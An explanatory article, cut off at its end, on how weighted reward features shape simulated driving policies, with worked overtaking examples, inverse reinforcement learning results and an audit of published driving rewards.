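# Weighted reward features in simulated driving: how the weights set a driving style, and where the behaviour departs from the intention

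## How weighted features become a way of driving

A driving simulator is a computer program that models a road, the cars on it and the physics of their motion. Engineers use simulators to train automated drivers, because a simulated crash hurts nobody, and to create the other traffic those drivers practise with. In both cases, somebody has to decide how a simulated car behaves, including whether it waits behind a slow lorry or pulls out, how much room it leaves and how often it changes lanes.

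Engineers commonly set a driving style by scoring the driving. They choose measurable features, such as speed or whether a collision occurred, give each a weight for how much it matters, and let a learning program search for driving that scores well. Raising the weight on speed tends to make the car more aggressive, and raising the collision penalty tends to make it more careful. But the weights do not determine the behaviour on their own, and simple arithmetic on one published score shows why.

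### How a simulated driver learns

The learning program usually works by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. The simulator advances in time steps, often of a tenth of a second. The *state* at each step is the whole situation at that moment, including where the cars are, how fast they are moving and where the lane runs. The simulated driver responds with an *action*. Kyushik Min's highway simulator, whose project page is called *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Self Driving Car Control*, offers five actions: do nothing, accelerate, slow down, move one lane left, or move one lane right.

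The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may produce probabilities for the actions instead of a single choice. After each action, the simulator computes a single number, the *reward*, from a formula the engineer wrote beforehand, the *reward function*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole drive. Training runs many drives and adjusts the network to raise the average return. A policy is *optimal* for a reward function if no other policy has a higher average return, but it may still drive in a way that passengers would dislike.

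Most methods also *discount* later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. Discounting therefore sets a soft limit on how far ahead rewards affect what the driver learns. This limit is measured in steps, so its duration depends on the length of a step. A hundred steps last a little over three seconds in a racing game that updates 30 times a second, and more than three minutes in a highway task where the driver acts every two seconds.

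Finally, a drive may end at the destination, at a time limit or, very often, at a collision. There is no more reward after that, positive or negative, and this matters a lot.

### The usual features

The measurable things in the score are its *features*. Each feature is a number that the simulator can compute from the driving situation. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the features of published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. The same handful comes back again and again:

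| Feature | A usual way to compute it | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | current speed, or its distance from a target speed | bonus for going fast, or penalty for missing the target |
| Lane position | distance from the lane centre | penalty that grows with distance |
| Proximity | distance or time to the nearest car | penalty when small |
| Collision | 1 in a crash, otherwise 0 | large penalty |
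| Off-road | share of the car over the pavement | penalty |
| Lane change | 1 for each change | small penalty |
| Overtaking | number of cars passed | small bonus |

Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a fixed collision penalty is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers therefore make the penalty grow with the square of the speed at impact. A short distance to the car ahead may be harmless if both cars are going equally fast, which is why Abouelazm and colleagues favour *time to collision*, the time until two cars would touch if neither changed its speed. If the progress feature is just speed, a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination.

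The table also mixes outcomes that people care about, such as collisions, with behaviour that tends to go with good driving but has no value in itself, such as staying in the middle of the lane or passing another car. Rewarding such behaviour is called *reward shaping*. Engineers do it because it speeds up learning, but a policy can collect more of the shaped reward while its driving as a whole gets worse.

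*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises against assuming that more features make a better driver, because extra terms make tuning harder and can give the learner conflicting signals about the task. The right list also depends on the task, since parking is mostly about final position, while racing is mostly about lap time.

### From features to the value of a policy

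A *weight* is the number that multiplies a feature before everything goes into one sum. (Some papers call it a coefficient.) Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the list of weights. The reward is then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) described driving as a trade-off between weighted features. They listed what a driver weighs on a highway (following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, reasonable speed, perhaps a slight liking for the middle lane), but said that although they were competent drivers, they didn't believe they could write down the weights. They instead used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which estimates the weights from examples of driving, and tried it in a small highway simulator.

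More often, people set the weights by hand. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that most earlier research relied on expert knowledge to choose them. Wang, Li and Chan (2019) say in *Quadratic Q-network for Learning Continuous Control for Autonomous Vehicles* that they tuned the weights manually over repeated rounds of training.

The linear form has one great convenience. The value of a policy is its average discounted return, and because the reward is a sum, the weights can move outside the average:

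value of π = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ] = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w · μ(π).

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many drives, and μ(π) is the policy's *feature expectations*, meaning how much of each feature it accumulates on an average drive, with later moments discounted. If a policy's feature expectations are 16 units of speed, 0.8 overtakings and 0.2 collisions, its score depends only on those three numbers and their weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore get the same score, even if any passenger could tell their driving apart. Anything without a feature, such as how nervous the car makes a cyclist in the next lane, in effect has a weight of zero.

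Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. (A learning algorithm with settings tuned to one scale may still train worse on another.) The ranking depends only on the ratios between the weights, so nobody can tell whether "minus 10 for a collision" is harsh or mild without seeing the rest of the formula.

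Multiplying only one feature changes the balance between features, and it's easy to do by accident. Speed in kilometres per hour is 3.6 times the same speed in metres per second, so switching to kilometres per hour without adjusting the weight makes speed 3.6 times as important. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) tests this in a small problem with two objectives. The experimenters first trained a policy with equal weights, then multiplied the rewards for the first objective by 20 and trained again. The learned policy switched to the first objective's best action, even in a version where the weights favoured the second objective.

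### An overtaking reward, worked through

A published example makes this concrete. Min, Kim and Huh (2019), in *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination*, trained a highway driver in Min's simulator, on top of ordinary driver-assistance functions. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of driving rewards, give the formula in an appendix. At each step the car earns

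- (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed, which stays between 40 and 80 km/h
- +0.5 if it overtakes another car
- −0.25 if it changes lane
- −10 if it collides, which also ends the drive.

The first line gives a reward of 0 at the lowest speed and 1 at the highest. The formula seems to describe a brisk driver who passes slow traffic, doesn't weave, and above all doesn't crash, since minus 10 looks large next to the other numbers.

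This car is now behind another doing 60 km/h, and the lane beside it is free. The following figures are illustrative assumptions and do not come from the simulator. The drive has 20 steps left, and rewards are not discounted. Passing takes two lane changes, out and back, and lets the car do 80 km/h for all 20 steps. If the manoeuvre goes wrong, it does so just after the first lane change.

Following earns 0.5 per step, which makes 10. Passing successfully earns 20 for speed and 0.5 for the overtaking, less 0.5 for the two lane changes, so 20 altogether. A crash earns −0.25 and −10, together −10.25. Let p be the probability of the crash. Passing and following are worth the same when

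(1 − p) × 20 + p × (−10.25) = 10,

which gives p = 10/30.25, or about 33%. This is the *break-even crash probability*: the risk at which the reward function is indifferent between a manoeuvre and the safe alternative. In general it is the gain from success over playing safe, divided by the gap between success and a crash. Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the choice between driving and staying parked.

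So under these assumptions the optimal driver pulls out whenever the chance of a crash is below one in three. Most gaps on a road are far safer than that, so it crashes less often than on every third attempt. But it also takes gaps that would be unacceptably dangerous by the standards of human driving, because the score doesn't discourage them until the risk reaches one in three.

We can't tell from the published results whether the trained car behaves this way, because safety functions can override the policy. Min, Kim and Huh added a collision-avoidance function, reasoning that even a well-trained network can produce unexpected actions. According to the project page, the safety functions block a lane change when there is a car alongside and match the speed of a car ahead. They could therefore hide a policy's tendency to take serious risks.

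The same page reports that the trained driver, using the camera and laser sensor together, averaged 75.0 km/h, 19.4 lane changes and 44.8 overtakings, which is more than two cars passed per lane change. The car evidently found a fast lane and stayed in it, passing cars without further lane changes, instead of pulling out and back for each one as in the worked example. This fits the reward, which favours speed at every step and penalises each lane change.

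### Why behaviour jumps

An engineer who finds 33% too bold will raise the collision penalty. As the penalty rises, the car's behaviour often stays the same for a while and then changes suddenly, rather than becoming a little more careful with each increase.

If a gap carries a 20% risk of a crash and the other assumptions stay the same, the policy that follows has feature expectations of 10 for speed and zero for the rest. The policy that passes has expectations of 16 for speed, 0.8 for overtakings, 1.8 for lane changes and 0.2 for collisions. Multiplied by the weights, these add up to 16 + 0.4 − 0.45 − 2 = 13.95, compared with 10 for following. Raising the collision penalty from 10 to 20 lowers the value of passing to 11.95, and a penalty of 29 lowers it to 10.15, so passing is still better. At 30, passing is worth 9.95 and following is better. The best behaviour at this gap is therefore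 the same for penalties from 10 to 29, but raising the penalty from 29 to 30 changes it from always passing to never passing.

The general reason is geometrical. Each policy can be plotted by its feature expectations on a chart with one axis for each feature. Every point on the line between two policies is also attainable, since, as Abbeel and Ng note, one can choose between them at random at the start of the drive. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable points form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners; *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) bases its proofs on that shape. Points with equal scores lie on a flat sheet whose tilt depends on the weights. The best policy is found where the sheet last touches the solid as it moves towards higher scores. This is at a corner or, in an exact tie, along an edge or face, which has corners of its own. A small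 change in the weights tilts the sheet but leaves it resting on the same corner, while a slightly larger change can tip it onto the next corner, which may be some distance away.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows the same thing by plotting each policy's score against one weight. Each policy gives a straight line, and the best attainable score follows the upper edge of these lines, with a kink wherever one line overtakes another. The best behaviour changes only at the kinks. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is piecewise linear in the weights. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) describes the solution as a finite set of policies that covers every possible weighting. A designer who tries a thousand weightings may therefore get far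 fewer than a thousand different driving policies.

*A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018) describes an extreme case. Its reward combined a penalty for each time step with penalties for accelerating forwards and backwards. In the three runs that put no weight on time, the agent learned to do nothing, which was optimal because a vehicle that never accelerates incurs no acceleration penalty.

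A second, less well-known consequence of corners is that no weights will single out a policy that is not at one. This is more awkward for anyone who wants a moderate driver. Suppose there are three ways to drive a stretch of road (again with invented numbers). A timid driver makes 10 units of progress with no collisions, an aggressive one makes 20 with 0.2 collisions, and a moderate one makes 14 with 0.1. With a weight of 1 on progress, the moderate driver beats the timid one only if the collision penalty is below 40, and beats the aggressive one only if it is above 60. No penalty meets both conditions. As the designer raises the penalty, the best policy switches from aggressive to timid at 50, and the moderate one is never best. Instead of moderation, the weighted sum offers a random choice between the extremes, so the car is timid on some days and aggressive on others. Roijers and colleagues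 make the same point with a mining company that would like to dig for two minerals at one site, when the weighted sum only ever recommends sites with one.

*Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions* (2019) argues that the optimal value changes smoothly as the weights change, and concludes that one can also interpolate between policies. It names automated cars that adapt immediately to a user's preferences as a possible use. The first claim agrees with the picture above if "smoothly" means "without breaks", because the two policies are tied at a kink and the best score doesn't jump there. But the slope of the best score with respect to the weights is the list of feature expectations, and that slope changes abruptly at a kink. The car's behaviour can therefore change completely even though the best score changes continuously.

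Some changes in driving are gradual, however. If a car can choose any steering angle or target speed, the set of attainable points may have a rounded boundary, and the optimum then moves gradually along it as the weights change. Varied traffic also makes the jumps harder to see. In the overtaking example, a collision penalty of size P gives a break-even collision probability of 10/(P + 20.25), which is about 33% for a penalty of 10, 20% for 30, and 8% for 100. As the penalty rises, the car stops taking the riskiest gaps first. It will therefore seem to grow gradually more cautious on a busy highway with hundreds of different gaps, but its behaviour will seem to change all at once on a test track that keeps producing the same gap.

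### The same weights, a different driver

In the overtaking example, some other inputs affect the result as much as the collision penalty does. Each row changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Following earns | Passing earns | Crash earns | Break-even crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | −10.25 | 33% |
| Collision penalty of 1,000 | 10 | 20 | −1,000.25 | 1% |
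| 100 steps remain | 50 | 100 | −10.25 | 45% |
| No overtaking bonus | 10 | 19.5 | −10.25 | 32% |
| +1 for every step survived | 30 | 40 | −10.25 | 20% |

The speed feature drives the overtaking because it adds reward at each of the 20 steps, while the overtaking bonus is added only once. A designer who reads the formula and sees a car overtake recklessly will suspect the +0.5 bonus, but in the row without it, the threshold changes by only about one percentage point. If the speed feature is removed and the bonus stays, a pass with two lane changes has a net reward of zero, so no risk is worth taking for it.

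The row with 100 steps keeps all the weights the same, but the longer drive allows more time at the higher speed to offset the same one-off penalty. As the number of steps grows, the threshold approaches a limit of 50%, but discounting keeps it lower. With γ = 0.99, an endless drive gives about the same threshold, 45%, as 100 undiscounted steps.

Since the horizon counts steps, the length of a step matters as well. If the simulator took twice as many steps per second, the same stretch of road would take 40 steps instead of 20, and the break-even probability would be 40% with the same weights. Knox and colleagues asked the first author how much simulated time one step represents, but he or she did not know, so they assumed a common default of 30 steps per second. If that assumption is right, a kilometre at 80 km/h takes 45 seconds, or 1,350 steps, and earns 1,350 points for speed. The collision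 penalty of 10 then equals the speed reward for a third of a second at full speed. Even a penalty of 1,000, which looked strict in the table, would give a break-even probability of about 29% over that kilometre without discounting.

A related problem is how a feature is defined. The reward on the project page differs slightly from the one in the survey's appendix: the lane-change penalty is −0.5 and applies at every step of the change. Suppose a change takes four steps. Passing then earns 16.5, compared with 19.5 if the penalty applied once per change. A crash just after the first change earns −12 instead of −10.5, and the break-even probability falls from 32% to 23%. A reader who sees only "lane change: −0.5" can't tell which behaviour to expect.

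The car gets the constant +1 at every step whether it follows or passes, but the constant still affects the choice because a crash ends the drive and forfeits all later rewards. In this example, it has the same effect as raising the collision penalty from 10 to 30. A negative constant is more worrying. Many designers subtract a little at every step to make the car hurry, as Abouelazm and colleagues observe. With −1 per step here, following earns −10, passing earns 0 and a crash still earns −10.25, so the break-even probability of a crash is 98%. When each further step loses more reward than it earns, ending the drive early avoids further losses, even if it ends in a crash.

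The calculation changes again if a crash does not end the drive and the car takes its penalty, then carries on at 60 km/h for the remaining 20 steps. The crash now subtracts 10.25 points but leaves 10 points of later reward, and the threshold rises from 33% to 49%. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) used such a set-up in *Facilitating connected autonomous vehicle operations using space-weighted information fusion*. They trained a lane-changing car on a circular track with 50 other vehicles, and each training drive ended only when it reached the limit of 1,200 steps.

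Traffic has the most direct effect because it determines how much there is to gain by passing. Behind a car doing 50 km/h, where following earns only 5, the original weights justify passing at up to 50% risk. Behind a car doing 70, they justify it only up to 17%. If another car doing 60 is just beyond the first, so that passing brings no extra speed, the threshold is zero. The same policy that would take large risks on an open road therefore stays in the queue, and can look patient to someone who sees it only in a traffic jam.

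A *driving style* is a recognisable pattern of trade-offs, such as accepting short gaps for the sake of speed. In this literature it is often a label that the designer attaches to a set of weights. Dong and colleagues describe how the weights are usually expected to affect driving. Their reward adds terms for speed and reaching the destination, and subtracts terms for collisions and lane changes. They write that the car will drive fast and aggressively when the first two weights are high relative to the other two, and will drive conservatively and arrive later in the opposite case. They are right about the direction of the effect, and the table is consistent with it. But how aggressively the car drives also depends on the units of the features, how many steps ahead are considered, what ends a drive, and the traffic the car meets, so the same four weights can produce reckless driving in one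 simulator and unremarkable driving in another.

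## Five driving styles in an early highway simulator

Abbeel and Ng tested their method of estimating weights on a simulated three-lane highway, using two minutes of example driving for each style. The car travels at a fixed 25 m/s (56 mph), faster than all the other traffic, and the driver only steers. Three of the five actions move the car smoothly into the left, middle or right lane. The other two move it off the road to the left or right, where it continues parallel to the traffic. The car can't brake, so leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a collision.

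The reward has 15 features. Five record the car's position across the road: off-road left, left lane, middle lane, right lane or off-road right. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths from −7 to +2. A distance of zero means a collision. One of the two researchers then drove in each of five styles:

- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, and otherwise prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off-road.
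- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there.
- *Right lane nasty*: drive off-road on the right, but come back onto the road to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle lane and ignore everyone else, which means hitting every car in it.

The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so each demonstration consists of 1,200 samples.

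### From a demonstration to a set of weights

Copying the demonstrator's steering wouldn't work, because the traffic is different each time. The algorithm instead looks for a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator. It does this in a loop:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin.
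3. If even that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its feature expectations, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the random policy wanders across the road and has collisions, while the demonstrator avoids them and mostly stays in the right lane. The first guess at the reward weights will then penalise collisions and reward driving in the right lane. If the best policy for those weights spends more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did, the next guess lowers the reward for that lane.

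Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that at least one policy on the list then scores almost as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. The proof doesn't identify that policy, so they suggest that the designer pick an acceptable one from the list. In the driving experiment, they ran 30 rounds for each style and chose a policy by inspection. The method therefore relies on human judgement twice, first in the demonstration and again when someone who knows the intended style decides which policy shows it.

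### Reading the weights

The published results cover six of the 15 features: the five positions and collisions. These are the weights behind each chosen policy:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
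| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The next table gives the feature expectations as percentages of driving time, with the demonstrator first and the learned policy second. It omits off-road left, which is close to zero throughout.

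| Style | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
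| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the algorithm mimicked every style, at least to the eye, and the second table mostly agrees. The nasty policy is the loosest match. It hits cars slightly more than its teacher did, but it spends 32% of its time in the middle lane where the teacher spent 47%. (The two right-lane demonstrations have exactly mirrored figures, down to the fourth decimal. That is odd for two drives steered by hand, and the paper doesn't explain it.)

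Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make intuitive sense. A collision has a negative weight for the nice driver and a large positive one for the nasty driver. The right-lane nice driver has a small positive weight for being off-road on the right, where it went to avoid collisions.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Both demonstrators spent 6.0% of the time in collision (72 of the 1,200 samples), although one was trying to hit other cars and the other was ignoring them. Their collision weights differ, at +0.1079 and +0.0094, but a driver who ignores other cars should have a weight of zero, and the middle-lane driver instead gets a small reward for crashing.

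The bonus comes from the way the algorithm sets the weights. In the simpler of its two versions, the weight on each feature is the demonstrator's figure minus the figure for a blend of the policies found so far. In the other version, the weights are proportional to a difference of the same kind. A positive weight therefore means that the demonstrator did more of something than those policies did. The position weights support this explanation. A car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the differences for the positions must add up to zero, and the five weights in every row do, within 0.0001 for rounding. The +0.0094 therefore means that the middle-lane demonstrator collided slightly more often than the policies in the comparison, not that the demonstrator wanted to collide.

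### Why the weights are not the driver's values

Weights from one style can also score a policy from another. This calculation is not in the paper and uses only the six published features. With the nice weights, the nice policy scores about 0.021 per step and the nasty policy about 0.011. The nice policy ranks higher, as it should, but the gap comes entirely from the collision feature. If the designers had left that feature out and kept the other weights, both policies would score about 0.021, with the nasty one very slightly ahead, because it keeps to the lanes as the nice weights require.

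The nine missing features, all of them distances to other cars, could change these scores. On the six published weights alone, the right-lane nasty driver earns slightly more reward in the right lane than on the shoulder (0.0590 against 0.0564), and hitting cars there adds reward, so the best policy would never leave the right lane. The learned policy spends 73% of its time on the shoulder, so the missing weights must be keeping it there.

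The ratio between two policies' scores is also arbitrary, so the nasty policy can't be called "half as nice" as the nice one. Subtracting 0.0318 from all five position weights lowers every policy's score by 0.0318 per step. The two scores become −0.010 and −0.020, and the nasty policy now looks twice as bad instead of half as good, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The left lane's small bonus becomes a penalty, yet the driving is identical because a collision doesn't end the drive in this simulator. In the overtaking example, where a crash did end the drive, adding a constant to every step changed the behaviour.

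Leaving the middle lane lowers the middle-lane driver's reward by at least 0.82 per step, so it would still hit a car rather than swerve with a collision weight of −0.8. A collision bonus would have to exceed about 1.09 to make it chase cars in the left lane. Ignoring the nine missing features again, any collision weight between those limits gives the same driving. An observer who watched this car hit everything in its lane could not tell whether its reward function penalised collisions, rewarded them or left them out.

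In inverse reinforcement learning, demonstrations generally don't determine a unique reward. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, is consistent with any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that different rewards can produce the same behaviour and that a single reward can have several optimal behaviours. The maximum entropy method picks the reward that matches the demonstrated features while assuming as little else as possible. This is a principled way to choose among the candidate rewards, but it can't establish which one the driver had in mind.

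Abbeel and Ng avoid the problem by promising something else. They guarantee the learned policy's performance, and say outright that their theory makes no guarantee about the weights. For any weights w whose overall length is at most 1,

|w · μ(π) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖.

The right-hand side is the distance between the two lists of feature expectations. If that distance is small, the two drivers get nearly the same score under every permitted set of weights, including the true set, so there is no need to find the true weights. On the six published features, the distance is about 0.05 for the nice policy and 0.19 for the nasty one, so the guarantee is considerably weaker for the nasty policy.

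A second theorem gives a number of demonstrations sufficient for the guarantee. With 15 features, an average error of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, that number is about 19,000 drives, and Abbeel and Ng had one per style. Worst-case bounds like this are usually far too pessimistic, but with so few drives, the evidence for the driving result is the tables and videos rather than the theorem. Abbeel and Ng could measure performance properly only in a separate test on a grid of squares, where they had set the true weights themselves.

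### When a preference combines two features

The guarantee also assumes that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Abbeel and Ng left other forms of reward as an open problem, and these are common in everyday driving. For example, many people like to drive fast except when a police car is nearby.

If one feature is 1 when the car is going fast and another is 1 when a police car is close, a weighted sum of the two rewards speed by the same amount whether or not police are near. The weight on police can make the car seek out patrol cars or avoid them, but it can't make speed good away from police and bad near them. Matching feature expectations doesn't help either, because two drivers may both be fast 60% of the time and near police 20% of the time, while only one of them is ever fast near police.

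Adding a third feature that is 1 when the car is both speeding and near police fixes this. With a weight of +1 on fast and −2 on fast-near-police, speeding is worth +1 on an open road and −1 beside a patrol car. The formula is still a weighted sum, but somebody has to think of the combination first. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) automates that step. Its method, FIRL, starts from a large collection of simple features and builds logical combinations of the ones relevant to the demonstration.

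They tested it on a simulated highway with two experts, a "lawful" driver and an "outlaw". Judging by the mistakes they list for the other methods, the lawful expert doesn't speed in the right lane, and the outlaw speeds except near police. The comparison included Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, maximum margin planning (MMP), which is another method that learns a linear reward, and a version of MMP that builds extra features. They gave this last version a head start by supplying the relevant speed feature. Errors are the percentage of wrongly predicted actions, and speeds run from 1 to 4.

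| Method | Lawful: errors | Lawful: average speed | Outlaw: errors | Outlaw: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 2.410 | 0% | 2.375 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 2.314 | 24.2% | 2.376 |
| MMP, extra features and head start | 24.1% | 2.410 | 24.8% | 2.538 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 1.068 | 27.2% | 1.056 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 1.054 | 39.3% | 1.055 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.053 | 41.4% | 1.053 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which had handled five styles in its own simulator, did little better than chance here. MMP drove a short distance and then slowed to speed 1. In the version with the head start, the lawful driver's average speed matches the expert's to three decimals. In the videos, however, both of that version's drivers speed in the wrong places, the lawful one sometimes in the right lane and the outlaw often near police cars.

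The linear form only partly explains the failure. Levine and colleagues attribute much of it to the many irrelevant features, which overwhelmed the methods that couldn't discard them. Abbeel and Ng, by contrast, had picked their 15 features by hand for a simple task.

In a 2011 follow-up, *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, the same researchers replaced the weighted sum with any reasonably smooth function of the features, and had the algorithm estimate which features matter. The task was again driving on a three-lane highway with police and civilian vehicles. The target driver goes as fast as possible, up to four times the speed of traffic, but avoids exceeding twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of the police.

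The experimenters knew the true reward, so they could measure how much of it each learned policy missed. With distances sorted into discrete steps, the new method was only modestly better than its rivals on the training road but far better on new random roads. The other methods had found rewards that fitted the original traffic without capturing the rule about police, and this error seriously hurt their performance only when the police cars were somewhere else. When distances were continuous, the linear methods had trouble even on the training road.

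FIRL could represent the rule, but it assumes that the expert makes no mistakes, and these demonstrations included some. In a companion grid test, it learned an overcomplicated reward under which the mistakes were optimal. The new method allows for mistakes by treating good actions as more probable rather than certain, and it did about as well with human demonstrators as with synthetic ones.

Levine and colleagues say that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear rewards, and that they would expect the linear maximum entropy method to do about as well if it were given good features. The experiments are therefore evidence against assuming that a list of sensible features is complete, rather than against weighted sums themselves. Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the weighted sum but learned the combinations of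 features, and report high accuracy in predicting real taxi drivers' behaviour from their GPS traces.

### Learning from drivers who disagree

All these methods assume that the demonstrations come from one kind of driver. Pooling Abbeel and Ng's nice and nasty demonstrations would give an average collision figure of 5.8%, almost the same as the 6.0% of the driver who ignored other cars. A policy that matched this average might be nice on half its drives and nasty on the rest, or it might hit a moderate number of cars on every drive, which neither demonstrator did.

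Recordings of real traffic are pooled in this way. One response is to assume a certain number of hidden driver types, then estimate both a reward for each type and the type behind each drive. In *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koev (2026) objects that this yields several rewards without indicating which one a car should use. Koev instead lets the designer choose a style in advance and steers a single learned reward towards it.

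The steering uses two hand-written scores. One covers the car's own progress, speed, collisions and arrival. The other covers its effect on neighbours, with a bonus for slowing down near them and a penalty for forcing them to brake. An angle sets the mix. At 0° only the car's own score counts, at 90° only the effect on others counts, and at 45° both count equally. During training, a penalty pulls the learned reward towards the chosen mix, while the rest of the objective still fits all the demonstrations.

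Koev trained three synthetic experts at those angles on a simulated junction without traffic lights, pooled equal amounts of their driving, and trained four learners on the same pool.

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic expert (0°) | 29% | 70% | 1% | 28 km/h |
| Prosocial expert (45°) | 25% | 54% | 21% | 16 km/h |
| Altruistic expert (90°) | 29% | 0% | 71% | 5.8 km/h |
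| Learner, no steering | 18% | 24% | 58% | 10.2 km/h |
| Learner, steered to 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% | 20 km/h |
| Learner, steered to 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% | 16 km/h |
| Learner, steered to 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% | 3.8 km/h |

The learner without steering arrived in 24% of drives, while its teachers averaged 41%, so it did not turn out as an average of them. In a simpler grid version of the junction, it stopped before the crossing and never went through, even with no traffic. Steering does produce distinct drivers from identical data, which is the main claim of the thesis. Koev also argues that the prosocial learner picked up extra collision avoidance from the altruistic demonstrations, since its crash rate was 23% ± 2.5 and its own expert's was 25% ± 1.5, but this difference could easily be noise.

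Koev still had to choose weights by hand for progress, speed, collision, arrival, each passing step and running out of time, and more for the effect on neighbours. At 90°, these weights produce the altruistic driver. It gets no reward for arriving, but waiting near the junction earns it a bonus at every step for each nearby car, whether or not that car needs the room. The expert trained on this reward never got across, and it still collided in 29% of its drives. Koev also planned to add deliberately malicious drivers, which would have resembled Abbeel and Ng's nasty demonstrator, but ran out of time to test them.

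## What published driving rewards prefer when tested

The weights alone explain why Koev's altruistic driver never crossed the junction. Anyone can check other reward functions in the same way, without training a car, by describing two drives that people would easily rank, adding up the reward for each, and comparing the totals with that ranking. Knox and colleagues did this for rewards published between 2017 and 2020. Most of the rewards they could test gave a higher total to a crash than to a parked car.

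The 19 papers in their audit include every one on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from venues devoted to automated driving. They examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a drive, so they had to write to the other nine papers' authors. The audit consists of eight checks.

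| Check | What goes wrong | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 use shaping |
| Wrong order | People agree that one drive is better, and the reward ranks it lower | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The car earns reward by driving in a way nobody wanted | one mild case |
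| Missing features | Something that matters has no feature | no count |
| Redundant features | Two features count the same outcome | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer adjusts the reward until the car drives well | all 8 groups who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Readers can't reconstruct the task | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a flaw. Knox and colleagues treat failures on the last four as warnings.

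### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The second check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that everyone with a stake would prefer the parked car. They estimate both returns without discounting, and assume that the moving car drives at a rewarding speed and incurs no needless penalties before the crash. The check covers only nine of the ten papers because the cars in the other one apparently can't collide.

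Several of the others use CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, presented it together with a reward function of their own. These are the returns for the nine rewards:

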